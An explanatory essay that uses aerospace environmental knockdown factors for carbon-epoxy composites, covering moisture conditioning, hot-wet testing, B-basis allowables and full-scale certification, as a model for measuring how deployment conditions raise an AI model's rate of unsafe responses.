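# Environmental knockdown factors and conditioning tests as a model for testing AI under deployment conditions

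## What is an environmental knockdown factor, and what would it measure in an AI system?

An environmental knockdown factor is a number aircraft engineers use to account for how much service conditions weaken a material. It is the ratio of a property, usually strength, in a given condition to the same property in a baseline condition, which is room temperature for material tests. A factor of 0.80 for heat and damp means the material loses a fifth of its strength in those conditions. Engineers use these factors chiefly for composites made of strong fibres in a plastic resin, such as carbon fibre in epoxy. People who test AI models have a similar problem because they measure safety mostly with short, direct prompts, while people use the same model in long conversations, with tools attached, and with requests that no tester wrote.

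A carbon-epoxy panel from the skin of a wing is very strong in a dry laboratory. After some years of service, its resin has absorbed water from the air, and on a humid runway in full sun the panel also gets hot. Heat and water have little effect on the fibres, but together they soften the resin. *Long-Term Environmental Effects and Flight Service Evaluation of Composite Materials* (Dexter, 1987), a NASA study, treats this effect as established. The resin softens around its glass transition temperature, which absorbed water lowers, so a wet panel softens at a lower temperature than a dry one. The loss of strength is modest under tension, because the fibres carry most of the load, but it can be serious under compression, when the resin has to keep the fibres straight.

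Engineers measure the loss of strength on coupons, which are small, simple specimens that they break in a test machine. They expose some of the coupons to moisture, heat or ageing, a step called conditioning, and then test those at the temperature of interest. In an invented example, dry coupons at room temperature break at 500 megapascals on average and hot, wet ones at 400. The knockdown factor is 400/500, or 0.80.

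Designers work from an allowable, a strength value set statistically below the average test result. A common allowable is the B-basis value, which engineers are 95% confident that at least 90% of the material will exceed. If the B-basis value of the dry material is 450 megapascals, the knockdown factor reduces it to 360 megapascals for the hot, wet case.

Metals need this treatment less. An aluminium alloy absorbs no water and loses only a few per cent of its strength at runway temperatures. Its strength is also about the same in every direction, whereas a composite's depends on how the fibres lie. The FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009), guidance from the US aviation regulator, lists environmental sensitivity and this dependence on direction among the reasons it is hard to determine where and at what load a composite will fail. Manufacturing adds further variation, because the material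 forms only when the maker cures the part. EASA's *Existing CS25.603 AMC Text*, a drafting document of the European regulator, therefore calls for an explicit allowance wherever a composite varies more than current metal structures do.

The size of the factor has to be measured, and it is sometimes small. The NASA memorandum *Hot/Wet Open Hole Compression Strength of Carbon/Epoxy Laminates for Launch Vehicle Applications* reports a low environmental knockdown for one rocket material, with temperature mattering much more than moisture. The worst environment also depends on the kind of failure. The FAA warns that hot, wet conditions are critical for some kinds, while cold, dry conditions can be worse for others. A material therefore has a set of factors, each tied to a property and a condition.

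### The ratio for a model

For an AI model, the property is the share of responses that are safe. Testers measure this rate on a set of requests in a baseline condition, a short direct prompt. They measure it again with the same model and requests in a deployment condition, which adds a feature of real use that may change the model's behaviour, such as a hundred pages of earlier text, a set of tools or an unfamiliar type of user. Then they compare the two rates.

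The two runs must use matching requests, just as dry and wet coupons should come from the same batches. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate in a rare category of harm has a very different real-world effect from a 1% rate in a common one. If the mix of requests changed between runs, the overall failure rate could change even if the model behaved identically within each category, and the factor would reflect the change in requests instead of the effect of deployment conditions.

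There are two obvious ways to form the ratio. Write p for the failure rate in the baseline condition and q for the failure rate in the deployment condition. Then:

- the ratio of safe behaviour is (1 − q) / (1 − p);
- the ratio of failures is q / p.

If a model is safe in 99.9% of responses at baseline and 99.0% in deployment, the ratio of safe behaviour is 0.991, which would look like almost no knockdown to a structural engineer. But the ratio of failures is 10, because the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.0%. Other invented cases show how much the two ratios can differ.

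| Safe at baseline | Safe in deployment | Ratio of safe behaviour | Ratio of failures | Requests per extra failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 0.990 | 100 | 101 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.991 | 10 | 111 |
| 90% | 89.2% | 0.991 | 1.08 | 125 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.80 | 2.8 | 6 |

For a panel, it makes sense to report the share of strength that remains, because designers compare strength with a load, and a panel with 99.1% of its strength will carry almost the same load as before. A rate of safe responses, however, already counts outcomes, and the harm comes from the small share of responses that are unsafe. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each response as a trial with some probability of failure, so multiplying that probability by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures. At a million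 requests a day, the model in the second row goes from 1,000 unsafe responses to 10,000.

When failures are rare, the ratio of safe behaviour is roughly 1 − (q − p), so it gives little more information than the difference q − p. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports the change from a direct-prompt baseline in percentage points and as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine that gives the number of cases per additional failure (the last column of the table). The number needed to harm was 14 for one scaffold (the software around a model that splits up tasks and feeds results back).

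The ratio of failures has weaknesses too. It doesn't show the baseline rate, so a rise from one failure in a billion to ten in a billion is also tenfold. It cannot exceed 1/p, where p is the baseline failure rate, so a model that already fails half the time can never show a ratio above 2. It is also hard to estimate when baseline failures are rare, which is where it matters most. If a tester sees one failure in 1,000 independent baseline trials, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, and the ratio is at least as uncertain. If the tester sees none, the ratio is undefined. Standard safety benchmarks make this worse because, according to Broadwater, they typically sample each prompt only one to three times, so a model that occasionally complies can look the same as one that always refuses. The ratio of failures is still the better form for safety work, provided that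 the baseline rate and its uncertainty are reported with it.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Broadwater counts every response that the judge does not label safe and coherent, including gibberish. A condition that only makes a model's responses incoherent therefore lowers its measured safety, though it might appear to make the model safer if only harmful content counted as a failure. Materials engineers have less to decide here because a coupon either breaks or does not.

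### Where the factor would enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. Developers of advanced models have started to adopt safety cases, including Google in a framework quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

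A knockdown factor would be part of the argument that connects test results to a claim about deployment. A hospital might want to claim that an assistant for its staff gives an unsafe response to at most 1 request in 1,000. Its tests used direct prompts and support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but staff will paste in long patient records. If further tests support the conclusion that such records multiply the failure rate by at most 5, the hospital can argue for a rate of at most 5 in 10,000, which is within the claim. If they only support an upper limit of 20, the hospital can only argue for a rate of at most 20 in 10,000, which is not enough to support the claim.

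Aircraft certification has a close equivalent, the overload factor. A manufacturer may test a full-size structure at room temperature, without soaking it first, if it multiplies the test load by this factor. The FAA defines it as a factor for matters that a test does not address directly, and says that engineers usually develop it from tests on smaller specimens. *Investigation of Static Strength Variability* (Seneviratne, Tomblin and Kariyawasam, 2021) also describes raising the load to make up for the environment. A strength factor of 0.80 would become a load factor of 1.25.

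One objection to using this type of argument for AI is that the statistical foundation of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering requires (*Correctness, confidence, and context*, 2026). Put that broadly, the objection would also apply to composites, because a B-basis value is itself a statement of probability. A more specific difficulty is that the next item may not belong to the population that the engineer tested. A composite maker works to a fixed specification, and when the fibre or the resin changes, the FAA expects new design values for all relevant properties. A company that builds on someone else's model may have no such control. Lee and colleagues note that the provider can update the model independently of the system owner, which undermines the assumption that the assured configuration stays frozen. A factor measured before an update might therefore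 not apply to the model in use afterwards.

### Neighbouring proposals

Engineers and AI researchers have compared their fields before, mostly through the safety factor, which is easy to confuse with the knockdown factor. The designer of an aircraft part uses both, applying a knockdown factor to correct for something that has been measured and a safety factor as a reserve against what is not known.

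In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for general-purpose AI, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, and track it through performance on component tasks or easier proxy tasks. They cite factors of 4 and above for fasteners on critical structures, and add that where so large a margin is impractical, engineers compensate with more frequent inspection and tighter process control. The margin they propose for AI measures distance from dangerous capabilities and doesn't estimate how much a long context or a set of tools changes the model's behaviour. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives a related example from bridge building, in which a designer divides the strength of the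 steel by, say, 3, and treats that 3 as a sum of uncertainties, some easy to determine and others much harder.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) expresses the idea mathematically. It uses θ for what is unknown about the match between training and test data, and R(h, θ) for the risk, or expected loss, of model h under θ. The safety factor is the largest value over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ), where R*(θ) is the risk of the best model one could have chosen knowing θ. Like q/p, this ratio measures failure, but its denominator is the risk of a different model, so it measures how much not knowing θ raises the risk more than it measures the effect of a condition. The paper's fairness example is closer to measuring the effect of a condition because it compares a single model's risk across two groups of people. The model's risk of harm for the protected group may be at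 most 5/4 of its risk for the others.

Broadwater borrows the testing half of the method in a procedure named after the accelerated stress tests used for electronics. The procedure stresses a model by raising its sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, or by making small changes to the prompt. Broadwater assumes no wear over time and caps the temperature at 0.8 in the main comparison to stay near common practice. An aerospace engineer's informal post, *A risk informed framework for AI use*, scores an answer for coverage in training data, closeness to known cases and stability, then multiplies the scores as engineers combine safety factors. In its example, 95% × 25% × 50% gives 12% confidence in a diagnosis of Lyme disease. The post presents these values as illustrations and concedes that the three sources of doubt are probably not independent.

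These proposals borrow different things from engineering and do not form an agreed method. Others use the comparison to point out what AI testing lacks. The post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* describes a metal rod rated for a load, a duration and a range of temperatures, and argues that language models have no such rating, so there is nothing for them to pass or fail. One reader replied that the rod is just as strong whether or not a standard exists, which is true, but the buyer of an unrated rod cannot know how strong it is.

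### What the comparison needs

The method carries over to AI only if somebody can list the conditions of use. Aircraft engineers have a short list, headed by temperature and moisture. The nuclear industry uses a design basis, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) explains as the worst environmental challenges that a system must handle. Developers of self-driving cars use an operational design domain, a description of intended operating conditions that Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* extends to AI systems in general. But work on the most advanced models typically looks beyond any particular context of use, as *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) observes. The sceptical essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* goes further, arguing that an engineer knows what a sensor must do within stated environmental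 limits, but that nobody could write such a specification for an AI able to found and run a company.

The effects must also be measurable. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), deployment condition accounted for more of the variation in both safety and accuracy than any other source examined, which suggests there is an effect to measure. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), however, every empirical evaluation relies on strong assumptions, including that the test inputs are sufficiently similar to those in deployment.

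The effects must also be bounded, because a safety case needs a limit for conditions that the measured factor doesn't cover. For a composite, much of that limit comes from physics. A panel of known thickness can absorb only so much water in its service life, and the FAA ties the moisture level in the test to that maximum. Bounding the effects on a model would require a comparable reason to think that the worst tested condition is close to the worst one users will create.

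## How are knockdown factors measured on conditioned specimens and applied to an aircraft?

To measure knockdown factors, engineers break dry and conditioned coupons at several temperatures and under several kinds of load, then turn each set of results into a design value. Finally, they apply the values from these coupons, which are a few inches long, to a whole wing or tail.

### Preparing and soaking the coupons

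A composite part starts as prepreg, thin sheets of fibre filled with uncured resin. The maker stacks the sheets, which become the plies of the laminate, and cures the stack under heat. Because every batch of prepreg and every cure differs slightly, the coupons have to come from several batches and several cures. *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems* (Tomblin, Ng and Raju, 2001), a procedure written for the FAA, gives two sampling plans. The smaller plan takes 18 coupons for each combination of test and environment: three batches, two separately cured panels per batch, and three coupons per panel. The larger plan takes 11 coupons from each of five batches. Technicians may draw slanted lines across a panel before cutting it, so that they can later reassemble it and see where a coupon with an odd result came from.

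Coupons for the "dry" tests stay in the laboratory at 65 to 75°F, where epoxy absorbs or loses water so slowly that Tomblin and colleagues do not ask for humidity control. The other coupons go into a chamber at 145°F (63°C) and 85% relative humidity. The heat speeds up absorption, but a hotter chamber may cure the resin further, and the FAA warns against any acceleration that alters the material chemically.

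Engineers follow the uptake of water by weighing. The strength coupons are poorly suited to this because of their size, and because many carry bonded tabs for the test machine to grip. The laboratory therefore soaks a "traveller" alongside them, a piece about an inch square from the same panel, and weighs that instead. If W_b is the traveller's weight at the start and W_i is the latest reading, the soak can end when

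|W_i − W_(i−1)| / W_b < 0.0005

for two consecutive readings a week apart. In other words, the weight has to change by less than 0.05%.

Whether to dry the traveller first depends on what the engineer wants to learn. ASTM D5229, the standard test method for moisture absorption, starts from a dry specimen when the aim is to measure how fast the material absorbs water. Tomblin and colleagues let the laboratory skip the drying if it only needs wet coupons, which is reasonable because a little water at the start does not change the moisture level at which absorption stops. After the soak, the laboratory can store the coupons for up to 14 days in a sealed bag with a moist paper towel.

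### How long the water takes

Water moves through a sound laminate by diffusion, from where there is more of it to where there is less. Seneviratne and Tomblin, in *Environmental Compensation Factor Influence on Composite Design and Certification*, describe the process with Fick's second law:

∂c/∂t = D · ∂²c/∂z²

Here c is the concentration of water, t is time, z is the position through the thickness, and D is the diffusivity, which measures how easily water moves through the material. The law assumes the laminate has no cracks or other channels that would draw water in. The plies near the surface fill quickly, while those in the middle can stay almost dry for a long time.

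For the laminate as a whole, the moisture content M after time t is

M = M_b + G · (M_m − M_b), with G = 1 − exp[−7.3 (Dt/h²)^0.75]

where M_b is the moisture content at the start, M_m is the content at equilibrium, and h is the thickness of a laminate exposed on both sides. G is the fraction of the uptake completed so far, and runs from 0 to 1. The equilibrium content depends on the humidity of the air, and the diffusivity depends on the temperature. That division is what justifies a heated chamber, since a coupon at 145°F ends up with the same amount of water as one at 90°F in equally humid air, only sooner.

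Engineers get both constants from a single weighing test. They plot the moisture content against the square root of time, which gives a straight line at first and then a curve that flattens out. The level at which it flattens is M_m. The slope of the straight part gives the diffusivity:

D = π (h / 4M_m)² · slope²

A laminate reaches 99% of its moisture uptake after about 0.54 h²/D, where h is its thickness and D is its moisture diffusivity, so doubling the thickness quadruples the time. Seneviratne and Tomblin calculated this time for the carbon-epoxy material T700/#2510 in the usual test chamber and in 90°F air. They chose the latter from military climate data as a more realistic extreme.

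| Plies | Thickness | Time to 99% at 145°F, 85% humidity | Time to 99% at 90°F, 85% humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10 in | 113 days | 0.8 years |
| 48 | 0.41 in | 5 years | 12.8 years |
| 354 | 3.04 in | 269 years | 697 years |

(Seneviratne and Tomblin's text gives about 13 years for 12 plies at 90°F, but their table and the formula both show that this is the time for 48 plies.) A thick fitting would therefore never saturate during the life of an aircraft. Engineers nevertheless commonly assume full saturation at 85% humidity, which is conservative. Seneviratne and Tomblin argue for more realistic assumptions, particularly for thick laminates.

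By the same formula, the 12-ply laminate absorbs half its water in about 9 days and 90% in about 45, but needs another 68 days to reach 99%. T700/#2510 absorbs about 2% of its weight at 85% humidity, so a 12-ply traveller weighed weekly would pass the 0.05% test after roughly eight weeks, with well over 90% of its final moisture. A 48-ply piece would pass at about the same time with only about 30% of its final moisture, because it gains weight so slowly that a week's change falls below the limit. The stopping rule is therefore sound for thin specimens, such as the tension coupons of Tomblin and colleagues, which are at most 0.12 inches thick, but it could make a thick part look saturated long before it is.

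### Testing hot and cold

The laboratory breaks the soaked coupons inside a temperature chamber fitted around the test machine. Technicians preheat the chamber and the grips, and attach a thermocouple to the coupon to check that it has reached the test temperature. Under the procedure of Tomblin and colleagues, a coupon may take no more than 5 minutes to heat up, and the test starts about 2 minutes later. A wet coupon begins to dry in a hot chamber, so a slow test would measure a drier material than intended. For tests below freezing, technicians hold the coupon at temperature for about 5 minutes before loading it.

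### How water sets the operating limit

Absorbed water lowers the glass transition temperature and therefore the highest temperature at which the material is usable. Engineers can find the transition by dynamic mechanical analysis, in which a machine repeatedly flexes a small specimen while heating it and records its stiffness. The stiffness drops steeply as the resin softens.

Strength tests show the same softening. Chavez-Salas and Castillo (2025), in *Toray 3960 T1100GC 24K 71E Unidirectional Prepreg*, analysed tests of a carbon-epoxy material for the National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP), a Wichita State University programme that publishes shared material data for aircraft makers. One test pulls a laminate at right angles to its fibres, so the resin and its bond to the fibres carry the load. At 250°F (121°C), dry coupons kept 79% of their room-temperature stiffness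 and 78% of their strength, while wet coupons kept 52% and 37%. When the load ran along the fibres, wet coupons at 250°F kept 89% of their strength.

The stiffness results also suggest that wet coupons soften mostly between 180 and 250°F. They kept 85% of their stiffness at 180°F, then lost about a third of their original stiffness over that range. Dry coupons lost only about 8% over the same range. This is what one would expect if absorbed water had brought the glass transition much closer to 250°F.

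The maximum operating limit is the highest temperature at which designers may rely on the material. It must be some way below the glass transition temperature of the wet material, because the resin starts to soften before the transition is complete. A limit based on dry resin would be too high for an aircraft that has spent years in humid air. Engineers test saturated coupons at the chosen limit to measure their remaining strength. They then treat these conditions as if they lasted for the structure's whole life, even though a real panel is rarely both saturated and hot.

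### One material, many factors

The NCAMP data show how much a knockdown factor depends on the way a part fails. The tests below used coupons with an open hole drilled through the middle to represent a fastener hole. A 25/50/25 layup has a quarter of its plies along the load, half at 45 degrees to it and a quarter across it. Each value is the mean of 30 coupons from five batches, in thousands of pounds per square inch (ksi; 1 ksi is about 6.9 megapascals). The factor relative to 70°F is in brackets.

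| Layup and load | −65°F | 70°F | 180°F wet | 250°F wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25/50/25, compression | not tested | 48.79 | 43.11 (0.88) | 35.72 (0.73) |
| 25/50/25, tension | 86.63 (0.91) | 94.99 | 104.8 (1.10) | 118.0 (1.24) |
| 10/80/10, compression | not tested | 41.43 | 33.95 (0.82) | 26.92 (0.65) |
| 10/80/10, tension | 60.43 (1.00) | 60.32 | 58.89 (0.98) | 56.65 (0.94) |
| 50/40/10, compression | not tested | 67.66 | 61.36 (0.91) | 50.88 (0.75) |
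| 50/40/10, tension | 144.1 (0.90) | 160.7 | 208.2 (1.30) | 229.7 (1.43) |

In the 25/50/25 layup, heat and moisture reduce compressive strength by more than a quarter but raise tensile strength by almost as much. Compressive strength falls because the resin softens. The usual explanation for the rise in tensile strength is that soft resin lets the load spread away from the edge of the hole, where the stress is highest. Cold resin is stiff and brittle, so the load spreads less and the coupon breaks at a lower load. The worst conditions for this layup are therefore 250°F wet in compression and −65°F in tension.

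That does not hold for every layup. The 10/80/10 laminate has only 10% of its plies along the load, so it depends more on its resin even in tension, and it is weakest when hot and wet. The laboratory did not test open-hole compression in the cold, presumably because cold is not the critical case. In coupons without a hole, compressive strength along the fibres was slightly higher at −65°F than at room temperature.

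The factor also depends on details of the specimen. At 250°F wet, the 25/50/25 laminate keeps 0.60 of its compressive strength without a hole and 0.73 with one. Curved specimens whose layers pull apart keep about 0.21 of their strength. Across all the tests, the factor for this material in this condition runs from 0.21 to 1.43.

An engineer who tested only open-hole tension in the 25/50/25 layup would conclude that hot, wet air makes the material stronger. A designer therefore has to look up the worst condition separately for each way a part might fail. Similarly, a tester who measured only how often long inputs led an AI model to comply with harmful requests could miss a rise in false medical advice, and a single factor for "long inputs" would hide the difference between the two effects.

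### From test results to design values

The factors in the table compare averages, but designers need allowables. The general formula is

basis value = mean − k · S

where S is the standard deviation of the test results and k is a factor that depends on the number of coupons. For a B-basis value and results that follow a normal distribution, k is 1.97 with 18 coupons and 1.78 with 30. It approaches 1.28 as the number grows, because 90% of a normal population lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The excess over 1.28 covers the risk that a small sample has given a misleading mean or standard deviation.

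Pooling data across environments can reduce that excess. The analyst keeps a separate mean for each condition but estimates the scatter from all the conditions together. For open-hole compression in the 25/50/25 layup, three conditions with 30 coupons each give 90 results, and k falls to about 1.65. Pooling assumes that heat and moisture change average strength much more than they change the scatter. The analyst therefore first tests whether the batches are alike, the results follow a normal distribution, and the conditions have similar scatter. If the data fail these tests and there is no engineering reason to overrule them, Chavez-Salas and Castillo calculate each condition separately.

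When the batches differ too much, analysts use an analysis of variance, which treats variation between batches as a separate source of uncertainty and often gives a much lower allowable. They also test formally for outliers. They kept the outliers they found in the open-hole data, including an unusually low compression result at 250°F wet, because removing a coupon like that would have raised the allowable even though the material was no stronger.

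#### An allowance for variation not yet seen

Test results often vary less in a qualification programme than in later production, because the supplier usually makes all the test material within two or three weeks and some nominally separate batches may share raw ingredients. The FAA's *Acceptance Guidance on Material Procurement and Process Specifications* (2003) accepts as few as three batches, but warns that the first batches of a new material may not represent full-scale production. It suggests further tests over time to expand the database.

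Until those tests exist, analysts can increase the measured scatter by a fixed rule. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The modified value, CV*, is:

- 6% if the measured CV is below 4%;
- half the measured CV plus 4 percentage points if it is between 4% and 8%;
- the measured CV, unchanged, if it is 8% or more.

The floor is 6% because composites have been found to vary by at least that much in the long run. Once the supplier has produced and tested about 8 to 15 production batches, analysts may use the measured scatter instead.

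In the open-hole compression tests, the measured CV was 2.3% at room temperature, which the rule raises to 6%, and 4.7% at 250°F wet, which the rule raises to 6.4%. This changes the B-basis values as follows.

| Open-hole compression, 25/50/25 | Mean (ksi) | B-basis, measured scatter | B-basis, modified scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 48.79 | 46.82 | 44.48 |
| 180°F wet | 43.11 | 41.14 | 38.81 |
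| 250°F wet | 35.72 | 30.87 | 31.42 |

The allowance lowers the first two values by about 5%. At 250°F wet, the hottest and wettest condition, it raises the value by less than 2%, even though it is meant to be cautious. The batches there differed too much to pool, so the value based on measured scatter comes from an analysis of variance. The modified method adds assumed scatter within each batch, which makes the differences between batches less statistically significant. The data then pass the batch test, and the analyst can pool them, which gives the higher value.

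Chavez-Salas and Castillo also advise caution with any B-basis value at or above 90% of the mean, because such low scatter may not last. The room-temperature value in the table is 91% of its mean even after the adjustment.

The table also shows that multiplying a dry allowable by a knockdown factor can give too high a value. The ratio of the mean strengths is 0.73, and multiplying the room-temperature allowable of 44.48 ksi by this ratio gives about 32.6 ksi. The allowable calculated directly from the hot, wet coupons is 31.42 ksi, nearly 4% lower, because pooling subtracts the same 4.3 ksi from both means and the hot, wet mean is smaller. Calculating an allowable for each condition avoids the error.

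AI developers could use a similar allowance for unseen variation, since a few versions of a model tested within a few weeks may also understate how much later versions will differ. But they would first need a record of how much safety results vary from version to version, because without it they would be guessing at a floor such as 6%.

Chavez-Salas and Castillo tell aircraft companies to assume that the published data do not apply unless they buy the prepreg to the matching NCAMP specification. A manufacturer that wants to use the published allowables may also have to run a smaller set of tests to show that its own process reproduces the original properties.

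### Carrying the effect into the full-scale test

An aircraft maker must also show that the structure as a whole is strong enough, which usually means that it survives its ultimate load, normally one and a half times the highest load expected in service. Engineers work up to this test in stages they call building blocks. They test a large number of coupons, then fewer joints and stiffened panels, and finally run one or a few tests of a complete wing or tail. The coupon tests provide the statistics, and the tests of larger pieces show whether the calculations still predict the strains and the kind of failure when loads combine and parts interact.

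For the full-scale test, the FAA describes three ways to account for the effects of the environment and of repeated loads in earlier service. A manufacturer can condition the whole test article, correct for these effects with data from smaller specimens, or combine the two.

#### Conditioning the whole article

The most direct method is to apply the repeated loads, soak the structure until it reaches the critical moisture level, and test it at the critical temperature. This method needs the fewest assumptions but is rarely practical. At the diffusion rates Seneviratne and Tomblin calculated, a 48-ply skin would need about 5 years in the chamber. The chamber would also have to hold the whole structure and the machinery that loads it.

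#### Raising the load

A manufacturer can instead test the structure dry at room temperature and multiply the load by an overload factor, but the FAA accepts this only if the building-block tests reliably predict the effect of the environment. The factor is 1.37 for a part that keeps 73% of its strength when hot and wet.

Seneviratne and Tomblin give a formula for an overload that also covers the variability of the material. They call it the static load factor (SLF), and apply it on top of the ordinary safety factor:

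SLF = (C_variability × C_temperature × C_moisture) / (F_variability × F_temperature × F_moisture)

The C terms for the composite and the F terms for metal are multipliers on the load. In an invented example, the C terms are 1.10, 1.20 and 1.10, and the F terms are 1.05, 1.02 and 1.00. The static load factor is the product of the C terms divided by the product of the F terms, which is 1.452/1.071, or about 1.36.

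Dividing by the metal terms limits the overload to the difference between the two materials. Certification practice developed around metal structures, which also vary a little and weaken a little with heat, so the overload has to cover only the composite's extra variation and weakening. Multiplying the factors also treats temperature and moisture as separate effects, although water weakens a hot laminate much more than a cool one.

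Another weakness of raising the load is that it applies one factor to the whole structure, when the NCAMP results show that different parts need different factors. For the 25/50/25 layup, a laminate with a hole needs a factor of 1.37 in compression but only 1.10 in tension (for the cold case). A test at 1.37 would overload the tension side and any metal fittings, and might break something that would have survived in service. Heat and moisture also reduce strength in compression and shear more than in tension, so a dry structure may fail in a different place from a hot, wet one, in which case the test would confirm the strength of the wrong part.

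#### Lowering the design value

The manufacturer can also leave the test load alone and make the correction in the calculations. Engineers load the structure at room temperature and check that the measured strains match their predictions. They then compare the stress at each point with an allowable that already includes the effect of the environment. The result is a margin of safety:

margin = allowable / applied stress − 1

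Suppose the analysis predicts a compressive stress of 28 ksi around a fastener hole at ultimate load. The margin would be 0.59 with the room-temperature B-basis value of 44.48 ksi, but only 0.12 with the 250°F wet value of 31.42 ksi. For a hole in tension, the engineer would use the cold value of 76.40 ksi because it is the lowest for that layup. This way, the engineer corrects each point for its own worst condition without applying an unrealistic load to any part.

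The weakness of this method is that the room-temperature test never breaks the structure under hot, wet conditions. The conclusion depends on the analysis and the assumption that coupons lose strength in the same proportion as the full structure. The FAA therefore asks for evidence from tests at intermediate sizes, where joints, cut-outs and out-of-plane loads can cause failures that a flat coupon does not show. A developer who corrected an AI system's safety record with factors measured on single prompts would need similar evidence from larger tests that combine prompts, tools and scaffold.

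#### Combining the methods

A large structure can be heated in hours, but soaking it can take years, so a manufacturer may test it at its critical operating temperature and raise the load only to account for the moisture it would absorb over its life. The heat softens the resin, so the structure is more likely to fail as it would in service, and the overload can be smaller than in a room-temperature test. The FAA also lets manufacturers propose a higher test temperature in place of moisture, provided the extra heat does not chemically alter the material. A dry laminate that is hot enough can be about as soft as a wet one at the operating limit.

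## Can the conditions of AI deployment be listed in advance?

Aircraft engineers can test a composite at a handful of temperatures and one humidity because they know where aircraft fly and what the weather is like there. For an AI tester, the list of deployment conditions matters as much as the measurements, because a condition missing from the list never gets a knockdown factor.

### Where the aerospace list comes from

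The US Department of Defense's 1997 handbook *Global Climatic Data for Developing Military Products* has 22 headings for conditions at the earth's surface, including ozone, hail, blowing snow and sand. The standard strength tests on composites cover only heat, cold and moisture. Engineers deal with many of the other conditions separately. The FAA, for example, treats hail as a kind of impact and asks for protection against ultraviolet light, fuel and hydraulic fluid.

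For most conditions, the handbook gives the most extreme value on record, followed by milder values according to how often they occur. The weather equals or exceeds the 1-percent value in 1% of the hours of the worst month, or about 7 hours in 31 days. This value applies to the most severe place in the world, excluding anomalous sites such as mountain tops. The Department of Defense reasons that designing for the record would often be too expensive or impossible, so planners accept equipment that works in the weather all but a small percentage of the time. However, it says designers should prepare dangerous items, and items that a single exposure could ruin, for worldwide extremes even if the military plans to use them in only one region.

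These figures are air temperatures, and a panel in the sun gets hotter than the air. *Analysis and Design of Composite and Metallic Flight Vehicle Structures* (Abbott, 2019) gives the usual defaults for the structure itself. An engineer can assume a maximum operating temperature of 180°F (82°C) for most paint colours without further tests, though black or dark paint may get hotter. The cold limit is −65°F in operation, and the limits for a parked aircraft are wider, at 212°F and −90°F. The engineer also adds the peak temperatures of any composite part near equipment that gives off heat, and the FAA wants those peaks for system failures as well as normal operation.

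The default humidity is 85%. Abbott, following an FAA policy statement, traces it to studies of long service in humid places around the world. Seneviratne and Tomblin cite evidence that it is cautious. A study of commercial aircraft found that a panel's final moisture level depends mainly on ground humidity, and that panels heated by the sun pick up about 30% less water than shaded ones. Most studies from the late 1970s and 1980s implied an effective humidity of about 68%. For one carbon-epoxy material, that corresponds to a moisture content of 0.95%, which matches what engineers found when they dismantled a Boeing 737 stabiliser at the end of its life. Its designers had assumed 1.1%, equivalent to 77% humidity. If the trend continues, 85% humidity would give about 1.2%, roughly 30% more water than the retired part contained.

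Engineers can also limit how long they assume the exposure lasts. *Environmental Factor Influence on Composite Design and Certification* (2022), a set of slides from an FAA-sponsored project of the Joint Advanced Materials and Structures Center of Excellence, assumes ten continuous years in the worst conditions, with no time at altitude or in drier places. By the diffusion formula, a 48-ply laminate at 90°F and 85% humidity would complete about 98% of its moisture uptake in that time, but a 354-ply fitting would complete only about 17%. The time limit therefore matters much more for a thick fitting than for a skin panel.

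### Dropping a condition

An engineer can also take a condition off the list. The FAA does not require environmental design criteria where existing data show that the environment has no significant effect on the material and type of construction, within the range of exposure being considered. The FAA's first circular on composites, issued in 1978, already included this exemption. The manufacturer needs data for that material before leaving out a test.

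*Advanced Fiber Reinforced Polymer Materials Guidelines for Aircraft Design Certification Process* (Tomblin, Andrulonis and Lovingfoss, 2019) describes a case in which engineers considered removing the hot-wet tests from their plan for a thermoplastic composite, whose resin softens on heating and can be remoulded. Such resins absorb less moisture than epoxy, so a screening trial was used to check whether moisture significantly affected strength and, if not, to decide whether to remove the tests. The final plan for single-direction laminates kept them but used one batch of material instead of three, which reduced the number of coupons from 18 to 6 for each property. Heat alone weakened the material considerably, as dry open-hole coupons kept 74% of their compressive strength at 275°F and only 38% at 400°F.

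Six coupons can reveal a large loss of strength because each one gives a measurement on a continuous scale. An AI tester usually learns only whether each response is safe or unsafe. If a tester runs 300 independent requests in French and sees no unsafe response, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 1%. If the baseline rate is 1 in 10,000, failures could be up to a hundred times as common in French and the tester might well miss the increase. Showing that the rate in French is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a failure. A small trial therefore gives testers much weaker evidence for dropping a condition than the engineers had from their six coupons.

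### Damage that no design criterion covers

The aerospace list is harder to define once it includes accidents. The FAA notes that very few industry standards describe the critical damage threats to particular composite structures in enough detail to set design criteria, so each manufacturer has to assess the threats to its own design. The FAA sorts the possible damage into five categories. Category 1 is damage that inspectors may never find, so the structure must still carry its ultimate load. Categories 2 and 3 cover damage that somebody will find at a scheduled inspection or within a few flights, respectively. Category 4 is damage from a known incident in flight, such as a bird strike, after which the crew limits manoeuvres.

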